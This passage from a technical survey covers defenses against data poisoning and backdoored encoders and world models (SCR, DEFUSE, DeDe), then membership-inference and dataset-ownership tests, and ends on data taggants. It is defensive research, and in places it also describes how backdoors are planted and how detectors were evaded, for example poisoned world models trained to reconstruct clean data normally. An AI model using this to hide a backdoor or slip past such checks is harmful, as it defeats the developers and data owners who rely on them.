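SCR removes clean images unevenly because it removes images only from classes that fail the screening. If the attacked class was the only one to fail, it lost about a tenth of its 5,000 clean images, ten times the nominal 1%. The effect could be greater on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class. The average false positive rate of 0.43% on that dataset amounts to roughly 210 images, or two-fifths of a class. The rates for the larger datasets look low partly because they include classes from which SCR removes nothing.

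After retraining, SCR's classifier was less accurate on the target class than one trained after removing exactly the poisoned images, by 2.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Overall accuracy differed by less than 0.3 points. As a control, Yang and colleagues removed the same number of images from each class as SCR had, but chose them at random. The attacks still succeeded 94%, 67% and 60% of the time respectively, so SCR's success comes from choosing the right images and not merely from shrinking the attacked class.

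### Why a large error is weak evidence

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced SCR's components one at a time. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of poisoned images caught, then the percentage of clean images flagged.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71 / 1.96 | 99.87 / 0.43 | 99.81 / 0.23 |
| Scores based on the size of the residual | 70.23 / 0.72 | 15.97 / 0.02 | 25.48 / 0.03 |
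| No screening of classes | 99.81 / 47.07 | 99.87 / 56.22 | 99.81 / 63.03 |
| Rebuilding from the class average | 90.51 / 0.58 | 77.48 / 0.01 | 44.44 / 0.04 |
| Rebuilding from the nearest trusted image | 18.13 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Rebuilding from the average of the five nearest | 80.08 / 0.37 | 88.36 / 0.01 | 65.56 / 0.04 |

When SCR used the size of the residual as its score, it missed about three in ten poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and most of them on the other two datasets, even though class screening had already narrowed the search correctly. This version also flagged fewer clean images, so its threshold was in effect stricter, and a looser one would have caught more poisoned images. Even so, the result fits the seaplane example, because the size of the residual includes everything the trusted images fail to explain, and most of that may have nothing to do with a trigger.

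Picket's experiments on tables support the same conclusion, since a detector that used only the total of the reconstruction losses did much worse than one that weighted each loss separately. SCR's score is also a weighted sum, but its weights come from the shift shared by the suspicious images, whereas Picket learns its weights from artificial victim samples.

Without class screening, SCR still caught the poison but flagged about half or more of the clean images. This happens because SCR chooses the direction *u* to fit the residuals of the inspected images, and with so many features it can nearly always find a direction along which they score high by chance. The trusted images are not used to choose *u*, so they score lower along it, and the threshold set from them is too low. This probably also explains why the attacked class loses more than the nominal 1% of its clean images.

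The screening depends on most classes being clean. An attacker who planted backdoors with many different targets would raise the median and the MAD, so the target classes might not stand out. The formula also fails with only two classes, because the median lies halfway between their two strengths and each class is exactly one MAD away from it, so *Z* is always 1 or −1. All of Picket's main tables have two classes, so a trainer would need a different screening rule to apply SCR to them.

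SCR also depends on its trusted images. It performed poorly with very few of them, and its performance levelled off at around 30 per class, which is 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. People are bad at spotting subtle poison with correct labels, which makes it hard to check that these images are clean. The type of network matters less. With each of the four types tested, SCR caught on average at least 98.9% of the poison and flagged under 2% of clean images.

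The averages above cover only attackers who did not plan for SCR, because Yang and colleagues evaluated an attack designed against it separately. Some of these attackers still tried to hide the usual signs of poisoning by adding correctly labelled images that carry the trigger. SCR caught 99.8% of the poison from one such attack on CIFAR-10, TaCT, but its false positive rate rose to 5.94%, or nearly 3,000 clean images.

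### DEFUSE: redrawing a picture from its representation

SCR needs the training set, which many developers don't have because they build on an image encoder that someone else trained. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, that other programs can use as input. OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder, for example, on 400 million pictures and their captions. Encoders like this are trained without class labels, so a detector that compares images with the same label cannot be applied to their training data.

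A backdoored encoder maps a picture containing the trigger to a representation close to that of the attacker's target. If the target is a banana, a classifier built on the encoder may label a triggered picture of a dog "banana". If the classifier would have labelled the same picture correctly without the trigger, the triggered picture is a victim sample for the encoder and classifier together.

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the representation of each incoming picture *x* still describes that picture.

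1. Run *x* through the suspect encoder *f* to get the representation *z* = *f*(*x*).
2. Convert *z* into four short vectors and give them to a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The vectors replace the written prompt that normally tells the generator what to draw.
3. Generate a new picture, *x̂*, in 20 to 30 steps.
4. Run *x* and *x̂* through a second encoder, *φ*, and compare the results.
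5. Flag *x* if the similarity is below a threshold, 0.1 by default.

The similarity in the fourth step is

*s*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*)·*φ*(*x̂*) / (‖*φ*(*x*)‖ ‖*φ*(*x̂*)‖),

which is 1 when the two representations point the same way. For a clean picture of a dog, the generator should draw a dog, perhaps of another breed and facing the other way. For a triggered one, it receives a representation that means "banana" and draws a banana or something meaningless, and the second encoder gives the two pictures a low similarity. If the original picture already shows a banana, the redrawn one should match it and DEFUSE should, rightly, raise no alarm.

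The generator is Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that normally works from text. Chen and colleagues trained it further for one pass over roughly a million ordinary pictures, so that it could read the suspect encoder's representations. They added noise *ε* to each picture and minimised

‖*ε* − *ε*_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*, *zW*)‖²,

where *x*ₜ is the noisy picture at step *t*, *ε*_θ is the model's estimate of the noise, and *W* is the layer that converts *z* into the four vectors. The training changed only *W* and most of the weights that connect the generator to its prompt. Everything else stayed fixed, so the generator kept its general knowledge of what pictures look like. A version without any further training had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.95 after it.

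The second encoder, DINOv2, also has to be trustworthy. A developer who has a trustworthy encoder may not need the suspect one, so DEFUSE makes most sense when the suspect encoder can do something the second cannot, such as matching pictures to text, as CLIP does.

### Why pixel error fails

Chen and colleagues started from the probability of a picture given its representation, *P*(*x* | *z*). A clean picture should be fairly probable given its own representation, and a triggered one should not. But they could not estimate this probability reliably, because a representation keeps the subject of a picture and discards most of its detail, so many different pictures fit the same representation equally well.

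Pixel error can be lower for a blank image than for one with the right content in the wrong place. For example, if the original is a row of four pixels with one bright spot, 0, 0, 1, 0, a generator that encodes the spot's presence but not its position might output 0, 1, 0, 0. That output has a squared error of 2, while a blank one, 0, 0, 0, 0, has a squared error of only 1.

Pixel error also depends heavily on the kind of image. Chen and colleagues reconstructed 150,000 web images and found that simple measures of texture, contrast and brightness explained half of the variation in pixel error (*R*² = 0.503), but under 7% of the variation in DINOv2 similarity. A pixel-based detector would therefore tend to flag clean images that contain text or fine detail. DINOv2 similarity has a different weakness, since images with crowded scenes or unclear subjects score lower even when they are clean.

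A third problem is the number of pixels. For random noise with *n* independent values, the total length of the error is close to √*n* and varies by only about 0.7. With 150,528 values, that variation is under 0.2%, so nearly all errors look equally large. Real pictures are not random noise, so this argument is suggestive rather than exact.

DINOv2 similarity performed much better than pixel error on the same redrawn pictures. Across three attacks, pixel error gave AUROCs of 0.735, 0.605 and 0.689, while DINOv2 similarity gave 0.997, 0.902 and 0.931. Combining DINOv2 with another measure of meaning did no better than DINOv2 alone.

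#### An earlier detector that used pixels

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, had built a detector that does the same job and is more similar to Picket. They trained a decoder to rebuild a picture from its representation and a few visible patches. They hid 90% of the picture in training and 99% in testing. DeDe flags a picture if the squared pixel error of its reconstruction is more than 1.5 times the training average. In their own tests on five attacks, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.0.

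DeDe did far worse when Chen and colleagues tested it on seven attacks. They attribute this to larger pictures, which are harder to rebuild. Picture size cannot be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues also used 224-by-224-pixel pictures in their CLIP tests, where DeDe got a perfect score against one attack.

The visible patches may be part of the problem. They help the decoder reconstruct the image well, but they come from the image itself, so the decoder can rely on them and ignore a false representation. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on small images of traffic signs. When the trigger was only four pixels wide, DeDe's reconstructions looked much like the originals and its AUROC fell to 0.824, while the attack still worked 96% of the time. DEFUSE, by contrast, gives its generator only the representation.

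### Results, false alarms and cost

The next table uses the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives about 0.5 on a balanced test. Some attackers only poisoned the encoder's training data, while others controlled the training itself.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | DeDe, AUPRC | DEFUSE, AUPRC | DEFUSE, recall | DEFUSE, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | Data | 0.52 | 0.81 | 85.2% | 81.0% |
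| CTRL | Data | 0.46 | 0.84 | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| BLTO | Data | 0.52 | 0.88 | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| CLIP Backdoor | Data | 0.59 | 0.96 | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| BadEncoder | Training | 0.67 | 0.89 | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| DRUPE | Training | 0.73 | 0.81 | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| BadCLIP | Training | 0.52 | 0.90 | 92.2% | 83.2% |

DEFUSE had the best score on every attack, tying with one other method on CLIP Backdoor. It needed no information about what the trigger looked like. It also worked on chest X-rays, skin lesions and aerial photographs, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.98, even though its generator was trained only on everyday pictures.

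Its false alarms are a more serious weakness. If half of the test pictures carried triggers, the recall and precision in the table imply false positive rates of about 8% to 23%. At those rates, almost every flag would be false when triggers are rare. The best threshold also differs between datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from typical similarity scores, but a straight line fitted to their results explained only about two-thirds of the variation (*R*² = 0.67).

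DEFUSE was also tested as a filter on a training set in which 1% of the pictures were poisoned. Each method could remove up to 10% of the data. DEFUSE found 92.6% of the poison from CLIP Backdoor, and an encoder trained on the remaining data had no working backdoor. It found 73.4% of the poison from BadCLIP, but that attack still succeeded 73.1% of the time because enough poison remained. For SSLBKD and BadEncoder, it found less than half. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean pictures raised recall to at least 99.8% on all four attacks, so a trainer who has that many clean pictures should use them.

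Another experiment tested repairing flagged pictures instead of rejecting them. The generator partly redrew each triggered picture, and the encoder processed the new version. This cut the success rate of CLIP Backdoor from 95.2% to 8.0% and of BadCLIP from 88.9% to zero. But accuracy reached only 22.0% and 28.4%, so most repaired pictures still got a wrong label. Withholding the prediction, as Picket does, would usually be safer.

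DEFUSE takes a lot of compute to run, because every check needs at least 20 steps of a large image generator. That may be acceptable for a few important pictures, such as medical scans, but probably not for every picture sent to a busy service. The defender needs only the encoder's outputs to set DEFUSE up, so a customer of an online service could do it in principle, but the training described above would take around a million queries.

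When Chen and colleagues attacked DEFUSE with full knowledge of how it works, its AUROC on a sample of 50 pictures fell to 0.78. Adding random noise to the pictures before the check raised it back to 0.90. DEFUSE was therefore more robust than MagNet, but the attack was not designed to counter the noise, and one that was might do more damage. Poisoning the generator's own training data had little effect, even with 30,000 malicious pictures.

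### How these choices differ from Picket's

| | Picket's filter | SCR | Picket's victim-sample detector | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Filtering training data | Filtering training data | Flagging inputs at inference | Flagging inputs at inference |
| What it rebuilds | Each value in a row | Features inside a classifier | Each value in a row | A whole picture |
| What it rebuilds from | The other values in the row | Trusted images of the same class | The other values in the row | The suspect encoder's representation |
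| Trusted material | None needed | 30 labelled images per class | None beyond the filtered table | A second encoder and a public image generator |
| Warning sign | An unusually high or low total loss | A residual along a shared shift | A weighted sum of values and losses | A redrawn picture with a different meaning |

The two training filters respond differently to poison because they reconstruct from different data. PicketNet trains on the whole suspicious table, so it can learn concentrated poison and then predict it unusually well. SCR rebuilds each image only from trusted images, which contain no trigger, so the trigger's effect remains in the residual. SCR requires trusted images, but a trainer who has them no longer needs to guess whether poison will produce a high or low loss.

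To detect damaged inputs at inference, Picket trains a detector on the mistakes of the classifier it protects, so the detector can learn to ignore damage that does not change the prediction. DEFUSE uses only the encoder, so it may flag a picture whose representation has moved even if the classifier built on that encoder still labels it correctly. It also cannot distinguish the errors that matter to a particular user from those that don't. However, one DEFUSE detector can work for every classifier built on the same encoder, while Picket's has to be rebuilt for each.

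### Poisoned models that reconstruct normally

SCR examines the training images and DEFUSE examines each live input. Someone who has just downloaded a model may have neither training images nor live inputs, and may try to judge the model by how well it reconstructs clean data. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this reveals about world models. A world model is a learned simulator that compresses what a robot or other agent observes and predicts what will happen after each possible action. Developers can download a world model and train their own controller on it.

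The researchers put backdoors into world models and then tested them as a careful user might. They measured how accurately each model reconstructed clean observations and predicted the next one, and compared four poisoned models with seven independently trained clean ones. Three of the poisoned models were within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth was a clear outlier.

Four models are too few to estimate how often such a check would fail, and the outlier shows that it can detect a clumsy attack. But the result is not surprising, because Riaño and colleagues deliberately trained their poisoned models to keep reconstructing and predicting clean observations well.

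## Testing a suspect model for use of your data

A data owner who suspects a trainer of using their records without permission is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded a world model. The model is already trained, and nobody will show them the training data. But the owner has a copy of the records in question and can start a test from those.

### The trainer as the adversary

Here the trainer is the adversary and the data owner is the defender. The trainer wants to benefit from the data without leaving evidence of having used it. They control all of the training, so they can mix the owner's samples with other data, paraphrase texts before training, stop training early, or fine-tune the finished model on something else. The owner usually sees only the model's outputs. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026)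 adds a judge, who must decide whether a text was in the training set without seeing that set, because it may stay confidential even during a lawsuit.

Use is unauthorised if the trainer needed permission and did not have it. Permission can come from a licence or from a person's consent. Many public image datasets are licensed for academic use only, so a company may break the terms by training on files that anyone can download. Whether trainers need permission for copyrighted work is still unsettled in the US.

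A technical test can produce evidence of use, but it cannot show that the use was illegal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US court held that training on books did not infringe copyright. As Ertan and colleagues point out, the decision relied on documents and the company's admissions, and the court considered no technical analysis of the model. Tests matter most when a trainer denies using the data and no documents show whether it did.

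### Which data, and what the owner can see

*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases. The trainer may have used the owner's dataset alone, the owner's dataset mixed with other data, unrelated data, or similar data that does not overlap with the owner's. The last case is difficult because the trainer is innocent, but the model may behave as if it had been trained on the owner's data. For example, a model trained on other people's photographs of dogs will also perform well on the owner's photographs of dogs.

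To reproduce these cases, they split the CIFAR-10 training images at random and treated one half as the owner's. Their test is for encoders trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture. The representations are more similar for pictures the encoder trained on than for other pictures. The owner measures this difference in the suspect encoder and compares it with the difference in an encoder trained on other data. The test was correct in all four cases, both on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class part of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, EncoderMI, an older membership test, correctly identified 80% of the models that had used the owner's data but only 20% of those that had not.

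A trainer might also use synthetic data from a generative model that the owner built, in which case the owner has no list of records to test. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers this case for a suspect classifier that returns only labels. The owner generates two new sets of pictures, trains a classifier on one, and runs both that classifier and the suspect on the other. If the suspect does about as well as the owner's classifier, the owner concludes that both learned from the same generator.

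This test correctly classified over 99% of suspect models on small CIFAR-style pictures, but only 78.6% on ImageNet-100, which has larger pictures and 100 classes. Only one in five suspect models in these experiments had used the owner's data, so clearing every model would have been correct 80% of the time. The test also puts the burden of proof on the trainer, because it clears a suspect model only if the model's accuracy is significantly lower than that of the owner's classifier. An inconclusive result therefore counts as unauthorised use.

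| What the owner can get from the model | What the owner can test | What else the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whether a classifier does unusually well on pictures from the owner's generator | A classifier that the owner trains on such pictures |
| Representations of chosen pictures | Whether hidden parts are unusually easy to rebuild | Similar pictures that the trainer never had |
| Pictures generated from a picture and a caption | Whether the output stays close to the owner's picture | An adjustable strength setting |
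| Pictures generated from a caption alone | Whether the owner's picture keeps coming back when the caption changes | Many queries |
| Probabilities for the words of a text | Whether the text is unusually predictable | Similar texts known to be unused |

### Why a low error becomes the warning sign

A data owner testing a suspect's model looks for unusually low reconstruction error on their own records, which suggests that the model was trained on them. Picket, which does not test for unauthorised use, instead treats a large reconstruction loss as a sign of a wrong value. The owner's records are presumably correct, so a high error on them is unremarkable.

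How low the reconstruction error must be to look suspicious depends on the record. A model can fill in a missing patch of clear sky without having trained on that picture. An average error of 0.30 on the owner's pictures means little if the model also averages 0.30 on similar pictures it has never seen. If it averages 0.40 on the unseen pictures, the owner has grounds for suspicion.

The effect behind this is memorisation. In *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat a standard definition for a record *x* with label *y*:

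mem(*x*) = P(*f*(*x*) = *y*, trained with *x*) − P(*f*(*x*) = *y*, trained without *x*).

If 95% of models trained with a picture label it correctly, and 60% of models trained without it do, the memorisation is 0.35. The owner has only one model, trained either with the picture or without it, and so can never observe both cases. Every membership test therefore needs a substitute for the missing case, usually a set of records that the model is known not to have used, called non-members.

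### Rebuilding hidden parts of a representation

A masked model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training records, much as PicketNet does. The contrastive test above does not work well on masked models, so Xie and colleagues designed DOV4MM, a test for data owners who can obtain only the suspect model's representations.

1. The owner takes 20,000 pictures from the published dataset and sends each to the suspect model twice, once whole and once with 75% of it masked.
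2. The owner trains a small network, the decoder, to predict the whole picture's representation from the masked picture's.
3. The owner measures the decoder's error on the remaining published pictures and on private pictures that the trainer never had.
4. If the private pictures are significantly harder to rebuild, the test concludes that the model trained on the published ones.

The difficulty of one picture is the mean squared error over *H*, the hidden positions:

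*R*(*x*) = (1/|*H*|) Σ (*D*(*e*ₘ)ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)², summing over *i* in *H*.

Here *e* is the representation of the whole picture, *e*ₘ that of the masked one, and *D* the decoder. The owner draws 1,024 pictures from each group, averages their difficulties, and repeats this 30 times. If *d̄* is the average difference between the groups over *K* draws and *s* is its standard deviation, the test statistic is

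*t* = *d̄* / (*s*/√*K*).

With invented values of *d̄* = 0.002 and *s* = 0.004, and *K* = 30, *t* is about 2.7 and the *p*-value is about 0.005. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. DOV4MM's rule is to accuse the trainer when the *p*-value is below 0.05.

The test was correct for all 14 ImageNet models, which were trained with ten masked training methods. The *p*-values were between about 10⁻⁶ and 0.03 when the owner's dataset was ImageNet, and at least 0.72 when it was one of three datasets the models had not used. The test also worked on language models such as BERT, trained on 50,000 or 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

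Some attempts to evade detection also failed. When Xie and colleagues continued a model's masked training on another dataset for 50 epochs, the *p*-values stayed at 10⁻³ or below. Adding a penalty for treating seen and unseen pictures differently worked no better. In another check, the trainer turned the model into a classifier. This was an easier test than it sounds, because only the new final layer changed and the encoder stayed the same.

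The *p*-values are less reliable than the verdicts. Forty of the 42 *p*-values for innocent models were above 0.9. If the private and published pictures had been equally hard to rebuild for a model that had seen neither, the *p*-values would have spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about four would have been that high. The private pictures in those three datasets were therefore systematically easier to rebuild. This happened to favour the trainer, but the opposite difference could have led the owner to accuse an innocent trainer.

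Repeated drawing makes any such difference look more certain. The private set was each dataset's test split. If the 50-class version of ImageNet kept the usual 50 test pictures per class, its private set had 2,500 pictures, and 30 draws of 1,024 used each one about twelve times, yet the *t*-test treats every draw as new evidence. On the full ImageNet, using 10 draws instead of 30 raised the *p*-values for two of three guilty models to 0.05 and 0.08, so the verdict can depend on the number of draws, *K*, that the owner chooses.

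Before comparing the groups, DOV4MM subtracts the difficulty of the decoder's own training pictures from both. This has no effect in a paired test, since (*R*ₚ − *R*ₜ) − (*R*ᵥ − *R*ₜ) = *R*ₚ − *R*ᵥ, yet Xie and colleagues report that the test failed without it on one model. Their sample code calls a test for independent groups instead of a paired one, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Redrawing a picture at rising strengths

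Many artists worry about image generators, which don't normally give users any representations. Some let users upload a picture with a caption and ask for a new version. A strength setting controls how far the result may depart from the upload. Near 0 the result is almost the same picture, and at 1 it depends only on the caption.

In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) found that when image generators make new versions of a picture, they stay closer to the original if they were trained on it. Their test generates ten versions at each of six strengths, measures how different each looks from the original, and keeps the smallest difference at each strength. A logistic regression then uses those six numbers to classify the picture as used or unused in training.

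The researchers took 100 pairs of similar photographs around San Francisco over two days in July 2024, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one photograph from each pair. The used and unused photographs are well matched because they have the same date, place and subject matter. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Strength | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
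|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption used in training | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Different caption | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The gap is just as large at strength 1, where the generator no longer uses the uploaded picture. Much of the signal must therefore come from the caption, which steers the model towards the picture it was paired with in training. An owner who does not know the caption used in training loses only part of the signal.

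The classifier was about 85% accurate and identified 74% of the pictures used in training at a false positive rate of 1%. On 74 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4's original training data, accuracy rose to 93% and the true positive rate to 90%.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Bohacek and Farid chose those 74 pictures because earlier research had shown that the model could reproduce them almost exactly, which is unusual for training data. DALL-E 2 made the unused pictures from the same captions, so the classifier may partly have responded to differences between original and generated pictures. The sample is also too small to measure a 1% false positive rate, since 1% of 74 pictures is less than one picture.

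The pattern also appeared with ten well-known pictures on Midjourney, a commercial service. But Midjourney uses a different strength scale, so the researchers could not run their classifier there. The method does not work on services without a strength setting.

### Changing the caption

Fine-tuning on 100 pictures leaves a much stronger trace than pre-training on billions. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests which alter the picture fail on pre-training data because the generator compresses its input and then adds noise, which erases small differences. An earlier test that regenerates pictures had an AUROC of about 0.60 on three older versions of Stable Diffusion and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on version 3.5.

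The proposed test, SD-MIA, alters the caption and leaves the picture unchanged. The reasoning is that if the model trained on a picture, many similar captions should lead back to it. If it didn't, small changes to the caption should make the results vary widely.

1. A language model rewrites the caption in three ways, changing the wording, the artistic style or the subject. "A cat on a chair" might become "a cat sitting on a chair", an oil painting of a cat on a chair, or a dog on a sofa.
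2. The suspect model generates ten pictures from each new caption.
3. Another program describes each generated picture in words, and SD-MIA compares both the picture and its description with the owner's.
4. SD-MIA averages the closest matches and subtracts the corresponding score for the original caption.

If the score falls only from 0.80 to 0.78 when the caption changes, the picture looks like a member. A fall from 0.70 to 0.58 is more typical of a non-member. (These values are invented.)

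SD-MIA's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.67 on all four versions of Stable Diffusion. It did better than seven rival methods, some of which had access to the model's internals, but its result is weak evidence that any one picture was used in training. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unused pictures, SD-MIA detects between 14% and 18% of used ones.

Owners with many pictures can do much better. For sets of 30, Qi and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.95. This is roughly what statistics predicts. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, averaging *n* of them gives

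AUROCₙ = Φ(√*n* · Φ⁻¹(AUROC₁)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.66, a set of 30 should reach about 0.99.

The same formula applies to differences unrelated to training. Suppose the owner's pictures differ slightly in style from the non-members, enough for an AUROC of 0.55 on single pictures. The AUROC rises to 0.75 for sets of 30 and to more than 0.98 for sets of 300. The owner could then mistake a nearly perfect test of style for a test of whether the model was trained on the pictures.

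Qi and colleagues tested for this risk with a classifier given only the pictures' features, not the suspect model's behaviour. It told members from non-members with 51.8% accuracy on one of their datasets and 53.3% on the other. Both figures are close to chance, though 53.3% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55.

Their tests of DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini took the supposed members from LAION, a public collection of web images, and the non-members from photographs posted on Flickr in 2025. The companies behind these models have not published their training sets, so nobody outside them knows whether the supposed members were used in training.

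### The missing false positive rate

An accusation is convincing only if the test rarely accuses innocent trainers. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an owner cannot establish this for a commercial model. The rate the owner needs is

FPR = P(the test flags *x*, given a model trained without *x*).

The probability is taken over many possible training runs. Researchers can estimate it in experiments by training new models without *x*. A data owner cannot do this for ChatGPT, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and could not afford the computation.

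A test's false positive rate is how often it flags models trained without the owner's data. Most published tests estimate this rate by running the one available model on other records known to be unused and counting how often those records are flagged. Suppose half of the models trained without a certain photograph can still reconstruct it easily, by luck, but none can easily reconstruct the other photographs. An owner who accuses the trainer whenever the photograph is easy to reconstruct will wrongly accuse about half of the innocent trainers. Testing one model on the other photographs would give an estimated false positive rate of zero.

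The other photographs or texts may also differ from the owner's. Unused texts are often chosen from those written after the model's training data ends, so they are newer. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows how serious this problem can be, using classifiers that have no access to the model. On one set of scientific papers, looking for dates in the text gave an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.678 for the published membership test. At a false positive rate of 1%, the dates identified 10.6% of the members and the membership test 5.9%. A test can therefore appear to detect training when it is only detecting the age of the texts.

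Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference. But the owner can then test only those texts, and the official cutoff may be wrong. The trainer might also have copied the owner's website a year before the cutoff, so that the training set included the older articles but none published after the copy was made.

#### Drafts and near-copies

An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts, as was proposed for language models in 2024. One problem is that final versions are usually more polished than drafts. Zhang and colleagues think a more serious problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write.

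In one thought experiment, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A trainer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data but keeps Wikipedia, which has many pages about Harry Potter. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", so the test will give a false positive even though the trainer never used the books. To measure the test's actual false positive rate, someone would have to rewrite the web as if Rowling had chosen the other name, then retrain the model.

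This argument is strongest for famous works. Very little on the web depends on one ordinary holiday photograph. An owner who chooses at random which photographs to publish also avoids most differences in date and style between the published and withheld ones, but few owners have done this in advance.

Near-copies make these tests less reliable, even for obscure records. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unused records that closely resemble used ones. They describe how a trainer in court could discredit the owner's expert by running the expert's test on such records and showing how often it is wrong. They argue that the tests can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorised, but not which of them the trainer used.

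Tests can also miss unauthorised use. Ertan and colleagues found that membership tests became much weaker when a trainer paraphrased the texts before fine-tuning on them.

The objection concerns proof, but weaker evidence may still be useful to an owner. A suspicious result could justify asking a trainer for records or help the owner decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost, though a court should not decide the case on that result alone.

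### Testing a whole dataset

One response to these problems is to test the whole dataset rather than single records. LLM Dataset Inference (2024), the source of the suggestion about drafts, combines weak signals from many documents into one verdict on the dataset. It still needs unused documents from the same distribution, and combining signals can also amplify small differences in style between the two sets.

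Recent evidence supports this. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that the method worked under controlled conditions, but dataset-level tests failed when the compared texts differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. A later variant uses a language model to write the unused texts when real ones are missing. It trains two classifiers to separate real from synthetic text, one using only the wording and the other using the membership scores as well. If the second classifier does better, the variant counts this as evidence that the suspect model trained on the real texts. On most datasets tested, wording alone gave an AUROC above 0.78, so the membership scores could add little.

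The variant was right in only 12 of 32 cases, worse than chance, and missed nearly all of the datasets that the models had trained on. It also gave a *p*-value of 0.007 for a set of Hacker News posts that the model had not used, a result that would probably have made an owner confident about accusing the trainer. The problem largely disappeared for ordinary web text, where the synthetic passages were hard to tell from the real ones.

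*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) looks for evidence that a model was not trained on a set of documents, since failing to detect training does not rule it out. Its method, PRISM, ranks the documents by a membership score under the suspect model and again under a second language model. If the suspect model was not trained on the documents, both rankings should mostly reflect how difficult the documents are, and so should agree.

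The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a document's two ranks. Suppose the second model ranks five documents 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If the suspect ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, then *ρ* is 0.9. If memorisation has shuffled the suspect's ranking to 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, then *ρ* is only 0.3. PRISM does not need unused documents, but it does need the suspect model's word probabilities, which many services withhold. It is also more useful to an accused trainer than to an owner, since two innocent models might disagree for other reasons, such as having learned from different kinds of text.

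*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) proposes a dataset-level test that needs neither unused records nor extra models trained for comparison, which would remove a serious practical obstacle. Any such test still depends on an assumption about how a model not trained on the data would behave, and a court would need a reason to accept that assumption.

### Recovering training data is a different task

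In all of these tests, the owner supplies the record or dataset and checks whether the model was trained on it. Someone reconstructing training data starts with only the model and tries to recover what was in the training set. Wen and colleagues call membership inference a decision problem and data reconstruction a search problem. The search is much harder because the number of possible images is enormous.

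Reconstructions may also be poor evidence that a model was trained on an owner's data. Model inversion, a well-known type of attack, starts with an arbitrary picture and adjusts it until a classifier is confident that it belongs to a chosen class. Critics say that this recovers only a typical example of the class. A plausible face produced this way does not show that the trainer used a particular person's photograph.

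Getting a generative model to repeat a distinctive text is far more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound proof if the passage is long and unpredictable (50 tokens, for instance) and the prompt is too short to give it away. Even if a model that had not been trained on the passage had a 50% chance of getting each token right, it would produce all 50 with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵. The passage must therefore have been in the training data, although it may have come from a quotation on another website rather than the owner's copy.

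Most training records cannot be extracted from a model, so failing to extract a text does not show that the model was trained without it. The other two kinds of proof that Zhang and colleagues consider sound require the owner to have marked the data before releasing it.

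## Marking data before release so that its use can be shown

Before publishing a dataset, its owner can alter a small part of it so that any model later trained on it gives a recognisable answer to a secret question. The technique comes from data poisoning, but the roles are reversed, since the data owner alters the records and the trainer doesn't know which ones.

Marking avoids the main weakness of tests that use unmarked data, which is that nobody knows how a commercial model would have behaved without the data. If the owner picks the secret answer at random, it is easy to calculate the probability that a model not trained on the marked data would give that answer by chance. But the owner has to mark the data before releasing it, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect images, notes that owners may have no chance to mark data already circulating on the web.

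### Data taggants

Taggants are physical or chemical markers that make a material traceable. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) applied the idea to image datasets.

1. The owner trains a model on the original dataset.
2. The owner creates several secret keys. Each key is a picture made of random pixels, paired with a label drawn at random from the dataset's classes.
3. For each key, the owner takes some ordinary pictures that already have the key's label and changes their pixels slightly.
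4. The owner publishes the dataset with the changed pictures and keeps the keys private.
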